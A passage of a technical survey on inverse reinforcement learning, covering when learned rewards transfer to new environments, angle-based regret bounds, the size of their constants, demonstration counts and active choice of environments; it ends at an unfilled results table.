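under r. One factor of 1/(1 − γ') comes from adding up reward errors over the future, and the other from repeatedly acting on the resulting mistaken values. Comparing total returns directly, as in the proof of the surviving upper bound, removes one of these factors. At γ' = 0.9, this lowers the limit from 200δ to 20δ.

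The bound measures estimation error but doesn't address the ambiguity among rewards that fit the expert. If we take r to be the true reward, the bound implies that the estimated cone contains some reward that transfers well, but an algorithm may return a different one. If it returns the zero reward, the nearest reward that fits the expert is also zero, and the agent has zero loss under that reward whatever it does. The nesting assumption doesn't prevent this, because both cones contain the zero reward.

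Nesting is also a very strong assumption when the reward can take any form. Every shaping term u of the source fits the expert, and so does −u. Under the assumption, the target policy must be optimal for both. The loss from deviating once from that policy is linear in the reward, so its value under −u is the negative of its value under u. Neither can be negative, so both are zero, which makes u a shaping term of the target too. Since the two shaping subspaces have the same dimension, this gives

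U_P = U_P'

Conversely, if the subspaces are equal, the formula for the fitting rewards gives the same cone in both environments. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the condition for transfer from a single soft-optimal expert, so it holds only where copying the expert would work just as well.

The experiments of Metelli and colleagues succeeded outside these limits. In a 3 × 3 grid, an obstacle in the central cell turned the agent back with probability 0.8 in the source and with probabilities from 0 to 0.8 in the targets. Copying the expert worked worse the more the target differed from the source, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy. The assumption can't explain this result, because the expert's policy was no longer optimal. The result can be explained by the use of rewards that depended only on the state and by the algorithm's rule of choosing the fitting reward with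 the largest margin between the expert's action and the alternatives. On 200 randomly generated environments, improvement was slower when a fitting reward was chosen at random than when it was chosen by this rule.

The assumption becomes more reasonable when the reward class is small. In the two-button environment, suppose the expert heads for state 1. A state-only reward fits this expert if and only if it assigns state 1 at least as much reward as state 0. After the buttons swap effects, the expert presses different buttons, but the same rewards still fit. Every fitting reward except the constant ones therefore transfers exactly.

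But a state-only reward is not always enough. Suppose a hall has one-way doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and the expert always goes to A. If the door to A is locked in the target environment, the observer can't predict whether the expert will choose B or C. A soft-optimal expert would have shown which it preferred by choosing one of those doors more often than the other.

Zhao and colleagues replace nesting with assumptions about how similar the source and target are. They estimate the formula that turns a value function and a set of penalties into a reward, and require the estimate to be accurate for every input in a given set. This again controls estimation error, but the observer still doesn't know which inputs describe the expert.

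### When only the new agent maximizes plain reward

Suppose the expert is soft-optimal but the new agent maximizes reward without regularization, as a robot might when it learns from people who sometimes make mistakes. Transfer is still exact if the learned and true rewards differ by a shaping term of the target, but this condition is no longer necessary. In a particular environment, multiplying the reward by a positive number or making a bad action worse also preserves the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* characterizes all the changes that preserve them.

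In this example, the expert is soft-optimal in the original two-button environment, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a true reward of 1 in state 1. Let d be the value of state 1 minus the value of state 0 under a reward that fits the expert. The true reward gives d = 1 and the reward log π gives d = 0, but any value of d is consistent with the expert's behavior. In the target environment, each button has the other button's effect with probability 0.1.

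A fitting reward contains the term −0.9 v(s') for the destination that the button used to have. In the target, this no longer cancels the expected future value exactly. The mismatch takes 0.09d from the button that usually leads to state 1 and adds 0.09d to the other. Under the learned reward, the correct button is therefore better by

0.9 − 0.18d

in both states. For the true reward this margin is 0.72. It stays positive for every d below 5, so all those rewards give a plain maximizer the correct policy. Above 5 the agent presses the wrong button in both states, and its regret is 7.2. A soft-optimal agent is less forgiving, because its action probabilities depend on the size of the margin and are correct only when d = 1.

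If the observer knows that no two entries of the reward differ by more than 8, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to the plain maximizer here, because reaching the threshold of d = 5 would require a difference of 8.6. Without such a limit, some rewards that fit the demonstrations still fail to transfer. Making the buttons more reliable raises the threshold but never removes it. If they fail one time in a hundred, the threshold is d = 50.

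The same is true whenever the target has a single best policy. If that policy stays optimal when we add any positive or negative multiple of a source shaping term u to the reward, then u cannot favor any action over another in the target, so u is also a shaping term there. So if the reward is unrestricted and unbounded, guaranteeing optimal behavior for every reward that fits the demonstrations still requires U_P = U_P'.

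With bounded errors, the surviving regret bound gives a simple test. Suppose every wrong action in the target costs at least Δ under the true reward. Any policy that takes one has a regret of at least Δ from that state, so the learned reward gives the correct policy if

δ < Δ(1 − γ)/2

In the example, Δ = 0.72 and the limit is 0.036. The test is conservative, because log π transfers exactly even though its error of 0.09 exceeds the limit.

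An agent that maximizes the learned reward without a regularization bonus may also behave the same even if the observer assumes the wrong temperature for the expert. Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows this temperature, and they add an error term to their guarantees in case the assumed value is wrong. But if observing two experts with the same temperature identifies the reward up to a constant, doubling the assumed temperature doubles the learned reward, again up to a constant, and the agent's behavior doesn't change.

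## How large is the loss when the expert's policy is known only approximately?

From a finite record of behavior, an observer can at best find a reward under which the experts are almost optimal. Such a reward can transfer badly even if the experts' environments pass the rank test for identifying the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the loss using the angles between shaping subspaces.

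### A reversed reward that nearly fits two experts

Their Example 3.3 has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and temperature λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small. Suppose an algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so the reward is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

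In the first environment the agent has no influence, so the expert takes each action half the time, and an agent with the reversed reward would do the same. In the second environment the expert has one weak means of control. With β = 0.1, it takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.476, while an agent with the reversed reward would do so with probability 0.524. Under the reversed reward, the expert's policy falls short of the optimum by only 0.013 in total discounted value. For small β the shortfall is about 1.1β², or roughly 0.0001 when β = 0.01. An observer would then need to see about 200,000 choices in state 0 to tell the true reward from the reversed one with reasonable confidence.

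Now let the agent act in a third environment. In state 0, action 0 keeps it there and action 1 moves it to state 1, which it can never leave. At each step in state 0, an agent with the true reward stays with probability 0.21, and one with the reversed reward stays with probability 0.96. Starting from state 0, the agent with the reversed reward collects 5.9 under the true reward, including the entropy bonus, when it could have collected 15.5. Starting from state 1, it loses nothing. If both starting states are equally likely, the transfer regret is 4.81.

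(The third law printed in the paper leads to state 0 only after action 0 in state 1, which would give a regret of 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 belongs to the law described here.)

The two experts' environments pass the rank test for every β above zero. In the paper's proof, this result depends on a determinant equal to 0.09β, and the test checks only whether the determinant is zero. That is enough for an observer who knows the policies exactly and can tell 0.476 from 0.524, or even 0.4998 from 0.5002. An observer with estimated policies can't always detect such small differences, and so needs to know how far the determinant is from zero.

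### Principal angles

With two states, each shaping subspace is a plane, and both planes contain the line of constant rewards. The second expert reveals more as the angle between the planes grows. If the planes coincide, the two environments have the same shaping terms, and the second expert adds nothing to the first.

The angle measures something different from the overall change in the dynamics. At β = 0 the book in Example 3.3 is closed, although one environment mostly leads to state 0 and the other mostly to state 1. A shift in the next-state probabilities that is the same for every state and action changes each shaping term only by a constant. As β grows, the angle θ₂ between the planes follows

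tan θ₂ = 0.64β / (1 − 0.45β)

Two shaping subspaces for n states have n principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the subspaces share only the constants, which is the rank condition for identification. The largest, θ_max, is zero exactly when the subspaces are equal, which is the condition for exact transfer from one expert.

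A computer can find the angles from the transition laws alone. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning each shaping subspace and takes all the inner products between the two sets. The singular values of the resulting matrix are the cosines of the angles. Proposition 3.9 of the 2024 paper adds that similar laws have small angles:

sin θ_max ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(n/k) ‖P − P'‖

Here k is the number of actions and ‖P − P'‖ is the largest factor by which the difference between the transition matrices can stretch a vector. The coefficient of ‖P − P'‖ also controls the effect of errors in estimated transition laws. It is 9 when γ = 0.9 and there are as many states as actions, so the true angle may be zero if the sine of the estimated angle is less than 9 times the combined error of the two laws.

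### How reward error and regret are related

To turn angles into a bound on regret, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first relate regret to the distance between two rewards, ignoring shaping terms. Let d_P(r, r') be the length of the difference r' − r after subtracting whichever shaping term of P makes it shortest. Their Lemma 3.6 states that an agent that follows the optimal policy for r, when the reward is really r', has a regret that satisfies

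(σ/2) d_P(r, r')² ≤ regret ≤ (1/(2η)) d_P(r, r')²

for two positive constants σ and η. Regret here is per step, meaning total discounted regret times 1 − γ, so the 4.81 in the example becomes 0.48. The lemma requires a steep regularizer, such as the entropy bonus, and a lower limit ν_min > 0 on the share of discounted time that any policy spends in each state.

The proof rests on a quantity called a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Let F(r) be the best per-step value an agent can achieve with reward r, including the entropy bonus, and let μ be the occupancy measure of the policy that achieves it. If the reward changes to r' but the agent keeps its policy, its value changes by the inner product of μ and r' − r. The best achievable value changes to F(r'). Therefore

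regret = F(r') − F(r) − ⟨μ, r' − r⟩

The last two terms together describe the tangent to F at r, because μ is the slope of F there. So the regret is how far F lies above this tangent at r'.

The same regret is also a Bregman divergence between occupancy measures. Let h(μ) be the cost that regularization imposes on the agent, which for the entropy bonus is minus the average bonus. Let μ' be the optimal occupancy measure for r'. At this optimum, r' equals the gradient of h plus a shaping term, and shaping terms are perpendicular to differences between occupancy measures. Substituting this into the definition of regret gives

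regret = h(μ) − h(μ') − ⟨∇h(μ'), μ − μ'⟩

For the entropy bonus, this is the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the first policy visits. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

The constants follow from the two forms. If h curves strongly, the agent responds gradually to changes in the reward, so F can't curve too sharply. This gives the upper bound, where η measures the curvature of h. The lower bound holds because F curves by at least some amount in every direction except the shaping directions, since any other change in the reward changes the policy. The policy changes very little when an action is already very rare, so σ depends on how extreme the rewards under consideration can be.

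To study transfer, we use the lower bound in the source and the upper bound in the target. If an expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, the lower bound implies that this reward is close to the true one when we ignore the source's shaping terms. For the upper bound to guarantee a small regret, the two rewards must also be close when we ignore only the target's shaping terms. In Example 3.3, the distance between the reversed and true rewards is zero in the first source and about 1.3β in the second, but 1.51 in the target.

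### Two experts and any target

Suppose each of two experts has a regret of at most ε̂ under the learned reward. By the lower bound in Lemma 3.6, the distance between the learned and true rewards is then at most

e = √(2ε̂/σ)

in both source environments. Let f be the learned reward minus the true one, with its average subtracted to remove the constant part. We know that f lies within e of both shaping subspaces, U₁ and U₂, and want to know how long it can be.

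In the two-state case, removing the constants turns the two planes into two lines that cross at angle θ₂. The points within e of both lines form a diamond whose farthest corners are e/sin(θ₂/2) from the center. When the lines are almost parallel, the diamond is long and thin, so f can be very long while staying within e of both lines.

The argument is similar in higher dimensions. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the angles that f makes with the two subspaces, so its distances from them are |f| sin φ₁ and |f| sin φ₂. Turning from U₁ to f and then to U₂ takes a total angle of φ₁ + φ₂, which can't be less than θ₂, the smallest angle between the subspaces. At least one of φ₁ and φ₂ is therefore θ₂/2 or more, which gives |f| sin(θ₂/2) ≤ e.

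This limits the error in the reward up to a constant. Constants are shaping terms in every environment, so the distance in any target is no greater than |f|. The upper bound in Lemma 3.6 then gives Theorem 3.10:

regret in any target ≤ ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

If ε̂ is zero and θ₂ is positive, the regret is zero, which agrees with the rank condition. Otherwise, the angle determines how much the experts' small errors can grow. The table gives the angle factor for Example 3.3 and for the two environments whose "stay" and "switch" buttons swap effects.

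| Experts' environments | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 3.3, β = 0.01 | 0.37° | 98,000 |
| Example 3.3, β = 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 |
| Example 3.3, β = 0.75 (the maximum) | 36° | 11 |
| "Stay" and "switch", before and after the swap | 84° | 2.2 |

All four pairs pass the rank test.

With more than two experts, we can still apply the theorem to the pair with the largest θ₂. According to the paper, the resulting bound can be far too pessimistic. For example, three experts can jointly identify the reward even though each pair shares some non-constant shaping term. Every pair's θ₂ is then zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

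The analysis also covers experts who are not exactly optimal for the true reward. If replacing the optimal behavior with an expert's actual behavior changes the expert's value by at most ε_mis under every reward in the class, the guarantee for two experts holds with ε̂ + 4ε_mis in place of ε̂. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not ε_mis, and the same angle factor multiplies both. Nearly parallel environments are therefore a poor choice for studying people whose behavior only roughly fits the model.

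### One expert and a nearby target

A single expert leaves the whole of the source's shaping subspace undetermined. The learned reward can still transfer approximately if the target's shaping subspace is nearly the same. Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible. The error f is then at most D long and consists of a source shaping term plus a remainder of length at most e. In the target, most of the shaping term is still harmless, and at most a fraction sin θ_max of its length is not. So the distance in the target is at most D sin θ_max + e, and by the upper bound in Lemma 3.6,

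regret in the target ≤ (D sin θ_max + e)² / (2η)

Theorem 3.11 simplifies this to

regret in the target ≤ (2/η) max{D² sin² θ_max, 2ε̂/σ}

When the expert's policy is known perfectly, the simplified bound is four times as large as the one it came from.

Better data reduces only the second term in the braces. The first term depends on how much the dynamics changed and on how large the rewards can be. Without a limit on the rewards, D is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

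The two theorems treat angles in opposite ways because the environments have different roles. A second source should rule out the errors that the first allows, so its shaping terms should be as different as possible from the first's. They must differ in every non-constant direction, so the smallest non-trivial angle matters. With a target, the errors that the source allows should be harmless, so the two environments' shaping terms should be as similar as possible. They must agree in every direction, so the largest angle matters.

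With only two states, there is one non-trivial angle. Swapping the effects of the "stay" and "switch" buttons makes it 84°. The swapped environment is an excellent second source but a very poor target, where an agent that uses λ log π as its reward loses 3.8 in total. If each button instead has the other's effect only one time in ten, the angle is 6.2° and the same agent loses 0.034.

With more states, a pair of environments can be bad for both identifying the reward and transferring it. If the two environments share an exogenous variable, θ₂ is zero and observing both experts can't identify the reward. If the rest of the dynamics changed completely, θ_max may also be close to 90°, and then a reward learned from one expert won't reliably transfer to the other environment.

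Unless the angle is tiny, Theorem 3.11 is less useful than the simpler inequality that also holds without regularization. With a perfectly known policy, the simpler inequality limits per-step regret to 2D sin θ_max. For the slightly unreliable buttons with D = 4, this limit is 0.87, whereas Theorem 3.11, which squares the distance and divides by 2η, gives 188. With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can have a per-step regret above 2.7, so only the simpler inequality is informative. Theorem 3.11 gives the lower limit only when sin θ_max is below 0.0005.

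### How large the constants are

Corollary 3.13 inserts explicit values of η and σ into the theorem for two experts. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), let R be the largest absolute value of any reward, and suppose that λ is less than D. For the usual entropy bonus, also called Shannon entropy, the number that multiplies ε̂ is

2H² D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / (ν_min² λ sin²(θ₂/2))

The paper also treats a steep form of Tsallis entropy, which is based on the square roots of the action probabilities. For that bonus the multiplier is

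4√2 H⁵ D n k² (2R/λ + 3√k)³ / (ν_min² λ sin²(θ₂/2))

We can evaluate both for a problem the size of Example 3.3, with n = k = 2, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1. If every reward entry can range from −1 to 1, then D = 4. Each state is the starting state with probability 0.5, so any policy spends at least 0.5 × (1 − γ) = 0.05 of its discounted time in each state, and ν_min = 0.05. We set θ₂ to 90°, the best possible angle.

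For Shannon entropy, the numerator is 1,600 × 4,096 × e²⁰, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁵. The denominator is 0.0025 × 0.5 = 0.00125, so the multiplier is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. For Tsallis entropy, the numerator is about 4.4 × 10⁹, so the multiplier is about 3.5 × 10¹².

Per-step regret can't exceed 2.7 with Shannon entropy, so the guarantee adds nothing unless both experts have a regret below about 10⁻¹⁸ under the learned reward. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to check this by subtracting one value from another. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the temperature raises the Shannon multiplier to about 2.5 × 10²⁷, but increases the Tsallis multiplier only by a factor of about 4.6. Lowering γ to 0.5, which also raises ν_min to 0.25, reduces the Shannon multiplier to 1.8 million.

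Transfer may still work despite such numbers. The theorem gives a sufficient condition that covers every environment and every reward in the class, so the true loss in a particular case can be far smaller than the bound. In Example 3.3 with small β, the regret in the target is about 0.44/sin²(θ₂/2) times the second expert's regret under the reversed reward. The corollary guarantees only that it is at most 1.3 × 10¹⁸/sin²(θ₂/2) times that regret.

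The comparison suggests that the bound's angle factor, 1/sin²(θ₂/2), is realistic but its other factors are not. As β shrinks, the actual ratio of target regret to expert regret grows like 1/β², as the angle factor does, so no general bound can replace the square with a smaller power.

Most of the excess comes from σ. In the second source, the expert's regret is 0.069 times the squared reward distance, but the constants give a lower bound of only 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ times. In the target, the regret is 0.21 times the squared distance, but the constants give an upper bound of 1,000 times. The proof derives σ using a lower bound on the probability that a soft-optimal agent takes its least favored action. The general bound is about 10⁻¹² here. But when β is small, the agent has almost no influence over its next state in either source, so with rewards between −1 and 1 it takes every action with probability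 at least about 0.12. Using 0.12 in the same proof reduces the multiplier by a factor of 10¹¹.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable with Shannon entropy, though. Suppose an expert at λ = 1 makes a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 10, and the observer infers a difference of 11. The expert's regret under the inferred reward is 0.000017, because the expert would very rarely take the worse action under either reward. If the true difference is 0 and the observer infers 1, the regret is 0.12. The reward error is 1 in both cases, and either error could affect a close decision in another environment.

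Under the Tsallis bonus, the probability of a bad action falls roughly as the inverse square of its disadvantage rather than exponentially, which is why the Tsallis multiplier contains no exponential. At a disadvantage of 10, the expert takes the worse action about once in 120 choices, compared with once in 22,000 under Shannon entropy. However, the observer can't choose a bonus for convenience, because the bonus is an assumption about how the expert behaves.

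### The windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle in a 6 × 6 grid with four moves and wind. A move went as intended with probability 1 − β, and with probability β the wind also pushed the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1, 0.5 and then 1 therefore made the two environments more different and increased θ₂.

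The experiment used ten true rewards, each assigning +1 or −1 at random to ten state-action pairs. For each reward and wind strength, the two experts supplied between 10³ and 10⁶ demonstrations of 100 steps, with λ = 0.3. An algorithm then searched for a reward under which both experts were nearly optimal. The experiment tested the learned reward in two targets: a grid with a south wind of strength 1, and a windless grid in which each action had the effect of another, so that "right" moved the agent down and "up" moved it right.

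More demonstrations and stronger wind both brought the learned reward closer to the true one, up to a constant. Regret was also lower in both targets when θ₂ was larger. The effect was greater in the grid with reassigned actions, probably because reassigning the actions changes every move, as swapping the two buttons did. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the true reward and on the random reward the search started from. The two experts' data had too little influence on some directions of the reward to correct a bad start.

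The experiment also needed a lot of data. Even the smallest datasets contained 100,000 choices per expert, in a grid with only 144 state-action pairs. The paper attributes this need to overfitting, because the method fits the observed frequencies of states and actions, including their random errors. The paper suggests using a smaller reward class.

These results support the theorem's prediction about the angle, but they don't test its constants. The search allowed single reward entries as large as 1,000. With entries that large and λ = 0.3, the exponential in the Shannon multiplier is greater than 10²⁸⁰⁰, whatever the discount factor. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing useful in any run, including those where the reward transferred well.

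### Later work on tighter bounds

The 2024 paper leaves open whether its constants can be improved and which conditions are necessary. Two papers from 2026 make progress on the constants by using the curvature near the true reward, whereas the earlier proof used the smallest curvature anywhere in the reward class.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are linear combinations of known features. They weight an error in the feature weights by the curvature of the optimal value in the direction of the error, so errors count more the more they affect the expert's behavior. If some reward in the class explains the expert exactly and the estimate is close enough to it, the squared weighted error divided by the temperature equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learned policy's trajectories, up to a fixed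 numerical factor. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by a fixed factor, whereas in Lemma 3.6 they can differ by a factor of 10¹⁸. The result also doesn't require every policy to visit every state.

They also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm. It matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic, but the two may differ when transitions are random. Both bounds apply to a single environment, and an error that matters little there may matter a lot in a target environment, as with the reversed reward in Example 3.3.

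Villin and colleagues extend the local method to transfer. Their regret bound depends on the ratio of the target's curvature to the total curvature accumulated from the demonstrations, in the direction where this ratio is largest. Unlike θ₂, the ratio depends on the target. A direction that the experts barely reveal makes the ratio large only if it affects behavior in the target. In Example 3.3 such a direction does affect behavior, and the ratio grows like 1/β². If the target also gave the agent almost no control over its state, the ratio would be much smaller, but 1/sin²(θ₂/2) would be the same.

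Their bound contains a separate term for directions that no source reveals. This term is proportional to the target's curvature in those directions and to the square of the largest allowed reward weights. It plays the same role as D² sin² θ_max in Theorem 3.11, and more demonstrations from the same sources can't reduce it. This is again only an upper bound, so a large value doesn't prove that the learned reward will fail in the target.

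## How many demonstrations are needed, and from which environments?

The bounds on transfer regret assume a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Finding one requires demonstrations, which take experts' time. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounded the number needed from each of several experts. Two papers from 2026 improve the rate, and in one of them the observer can also choose the environments in which to watch the expert.

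### A first guarantee for several experts

The 2024 algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward and finds a nearly optimal policy for it in each expert's environment. It runs these policies and counts how often they visit each state-action pair. Then it lowers the reward of pairs its policies visit more often than the experts did, and raises the reward of pairs they visit less often. Each update is a small step downhill on the experts' total regret, which is a convex function of the reward, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. After many updates, the algorithm returns the average of all the rewards it has tried.

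Theorem 4.1 assumes that the absolute values of all the reward's entries sum to at most 1. With K experts, n states and k actions, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every expert has a per-step regret of at most ε̂ under the learned reward. The appendix shows that this takes 256K²/ε̂² updates and

N = 128 K log(6nk/δ) / ε̂²

demonstrations from each expert. For two experts, two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε̂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 16 million demonstrations of 77 steps from each expert, and 10 million updates.

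To get an end-to-end guarantee, we combine this with the angle-based theorem for two experts, which bounds regret in any target by some multiple C of ε̂. Guaranteeing a regret of at most ε therefore requires ε̂ = ε/C, so N grows as C²/ε². Since C is proportional to 1/sin²(θ₂/2), N scales as 1/θ₂⁴ when the angle θ₂ is small. With the published constants for Shannon entropy, λ = 1, a uniform starting distribution and the best possible angle, guaranteeing a per-step regret of 0.1 in this tiny problem takes about 10⁴¹ demonstrations.

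Part of the excess comes from the 1/ε̂² rate. With N demonstrations, the observed visit frequencies are off by about 1/√N, and the proof allows the regret to be as large as that error. But near the optimum, regret grows with the square of the error. Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between the same two actions, and the observer estimates their difference in reward from N choices. The average regret is then about λ/(2N) when N is large, so 100 choices at λ = 1 give a regret of about 0.005. Halving the regret therefore takes twice as much data, whereas the 1/ε̂² rate implies four times as much.

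### Faster rates in the source environment

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this 1/N rate holds much more generally. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume an entropy bonus, a fixed number of time steps and a reward that is a linear combination of known features with bounded weights. They also assume that every change in the weights would change the expert's behavior. If some changes would leave behavior the same, the analysis extends to the part of the reward that behavior reveals. The theorem measures error relative to the best reward in the class, so no reward in the class has to explain the expert perfectly.

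For large enough N, the squared curvature-weighted error described earlier is then at most a constant times

d⋆ log(1/δ) / N

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N². The number d⋆, called the effective dimension, equals the temperature times the number of features when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. The required N depends on how strongly behavior responds to the weights, which the observer doesn't know in advance. Another version of the theorem has no such threshold but has larger constants.

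Random transitions can make d⋆ larger, because the method's estimate depends on how the expert's choices turned out as well as on the choices themselves. In the earlier coin game, where the agent chooses between a sure 1 coin and a gamble on 0 or 2, the method compares the number of coins the expert collected with the number expected under a candidate reward. If the expert's gambles happened to pay off, the extra coins count as evidence that the expert likes coins. Maximum likelihood avoids this mistake by fitting only the choices the expert made in each state. But its loss is not convex when transitions are random, so a search may fail to find the best reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this case.

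As noted earlier, these results concern the source environment alone, so they don't limit the regret in a target.

### How much an environment reveals

Villin and colleagues extend the fast rate to transfer. In each round, their observer chooses an environment from a finite list and receives m demonstrations of T steps each. The environments share the same unknown reward, which is a weighted sum of known features, as in *Fast Rates*. This setup suits a robotics lab, which can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

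The curvature of the optimal value in an environment P measures how much demonstrations from P reveal about the reward. This curvature is the matrix H_P of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the reward's feature weights w. If the curvature is high in some direction, the optimal policy is sensitive to changes in the reward in that direction, so a few demonstrations reveal a lot. The curvature is zero for shaping terms and for rewards in states the agent can't reach, so no number of demonstrations from P would reveal them.

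For example, suppose an agent presses "left" or "right", enters one of the rooms A, B and C, and collects the reward there. The observer knows that C is worth 0 and wants to learn the values of A and B. In nine of the ten available environments, "left" leads to A and "right" to C. In the tenth, "left" leads to B and "right" to C. Suppose A and B are also worth 0 and λ = 1, so the expert presses each button half the time. If A is worth a, the optimal value in the first nine environments is log(exp(a) + 1), and its second derivative at a = 0 is 0.25, so each demonstration there adds 0.25 to the information about A and nothing to the information about B. Each demonstration in the tenth environment adds 0.25 to the information about B and nothing to the information about A.

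Let H_k be the sum of the curvature matrices, at the true reward, of the environments chosen in the first k rounds. Lemma 3.1 states that after enough rounds, the estimate w_k satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(w_k − w)ᵀ H_k (w_k − w) ≤ β_k²

where β_k² is about 40 d⋆ log(3d⋆km/(λδ))/m. The true weights w therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in well-studied directions and wide in the others.

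(The estimate comes from a loss like the one in *Fast Rates*, with one correction. In the coin game, where the expert's choices don't reveal whether it likes coins, lucky gambles would push the inferred liking to the largest value allowed, because nothing in the data opposes them. Villin and colleagues avoid this by removing from each environment's loss all directions in which its curvature is zero.)

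To get from the ellipsoid to regret, they use the ratio of curvatures mentioned earlier, which they call the information gain of an environment P:

g_k(P) = the largest value of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v) over directions v that the available environments reveal

Lemma 3.2 then bounds the regret in P:

regret in P ≤ g_k(P) β_k²

The proof uses the fact that the regret equals the gap between the optimal value function and its tangent. Near the true reward, this gap is at most (w_k − w)ᵀ H_P (w_k − w), which by the definition of the gain is at most g_k(P) (w_k − w)ᵀ H_k (w_k − w). Lemma 3.1 bounds (w_k − w)ᵀ H_k (w_k − w) by β_k², so the regret is at most g_k(P) β_k².

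In the example, an observer who watches one demonstration per round for 100 rounds, visiting the ten environments equally often, collects 22.5 units of information about A but only 2.5 about B. The gain of the tenth environment is then 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, and the average regret there is about 0.05. If the observer instead watches 50 demonstrations that are informative about A and 50 that are informative about B, the largest gain falls to 0.02 and the average regret in every environment is about 0.01.

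### The warm-up and the active phase

The observer can't compute the gains exactly because curvature depends on the true reward. Using the current estimate instead works only if that estimate is already fairly good. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the observer cycles through the whole list until even the least-studied direction has enough information. In the active phase that follows, each round has three steps:

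1. Estimate every environment's curvature and gain at the current reward.
2. Watch the expert in the environment with the largest estimated gain.
3. Fit the reward again to all the demonstrations so far.

This reduces regret everywhere on the list, because the gains can't stay large. Each round multiplies the determinant of H_k by at least one plus the gain of the chosen environment. But each environment's curvature is bounded, so the logarithm of the determinant can grow by only about q log k in total, where q is the number of independent directions the list reveals. The average chosen gain is therefore at most about q log k divided by the number of active rounds. Every other environment's gain is at most a constant factor larger than the chosen one's, so it shrinks too.

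Theorem 3.6 combines this with Lemma 3.2. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and m is at most d⋆T²/λ, then after N demonstrations in total the regret in every environment on the list is at most a constant times

d⋆ q log(N) log(d⋆N/(λδ)) / N

Ignoring logarithms, this is the Õ(1/N) rate. The number of environments doesn't appear in it, though a longer list can lengthen the warm-up. If the learner instead cycles through the list throughout, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of q. The example has ten environments but only two unknown values, and active choice does reduce the largest regret fivefold.

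The result also holds if the expert is slightly wrong about the task, or more or less random than the observer assumes, as long as a single nearby reward explains the behavior in every environment. The bound then adds the expert's regret, up to a constant factor, whereas the 2024 theorem multiplies that regret by an angle factor.

The theorem's weakness is its long warm-up. The required information grows with the fourth power of the number of steps T and, for a given d⋆, with the inverse square of the temperature λ. The paper's experiments used T = 100 and λ = 0.05. With those values and δ = 0.05, the condition would require more than ten million demonstrations even if the environments revealed only one direction of the reward. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

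### Environments outside the list

Theorem 3.7 covers a target that the observer could not visit. Ignoring logarithms, the regret there is at most of order

d⋆ q / N + g⊥(P) B²

where B is the largest length allowed for the weight vector and g⊥(P) is the target's greatest curvature in directions that no environment on the list reveals. As noted earlier, more data can't reduce the second term. Only adding different environments to the list can reduce this bias.

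In the example, the bias is zero in a new environment where "left" leads to A and "right" to B, because the observer has learned the value of both rooms. But suppose "left" leads to a room D, worth 2, that no button on the list reached. If the algorithm leaves D's value at the initial guess of zero, the agent presses each button half the time, and its regret is 0.43 however many demonstrations the observer has seen.

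The compact form of the theorem omits a factor that multiplies both terms and grows exponentially with s. The quantity s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the directions that matter in the target extend beyond those the list reveals. In the experiments' settings, the factor already exceeds 10¹⁷² at s = 0.001, so the theorem is informative in those settings only if the list covers almost everything that matters in the target.

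### How much active choice saves in practice

Villin and colleagues tested the method with one demonstration per round and averaged the results over 20 runs. They set the warm-up to a third of the rounds and also tried a version with no warm-up. The closest competitor is a 2024 environment-design method by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis. It chooses the environment where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. In earlier experiments, it needed fewer demonstrations than random choice, but it has no theoretical guarantee. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems it must solve for each choice grows with both the number of rounds so far and the number of environments. The new rule reuses policies the algorithm has already computed while fitting the reward.

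One experiment used lists of ten random deterministic environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, each method was tested on 1,000 new environments with random transitions. The table gives the largest regret for two types of list. The "uniform" lists came from a search for environments that all differed from each other about equally. In the "uneven" lists, some environments differed from the rest much more than others did.

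| Method | Uniform list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
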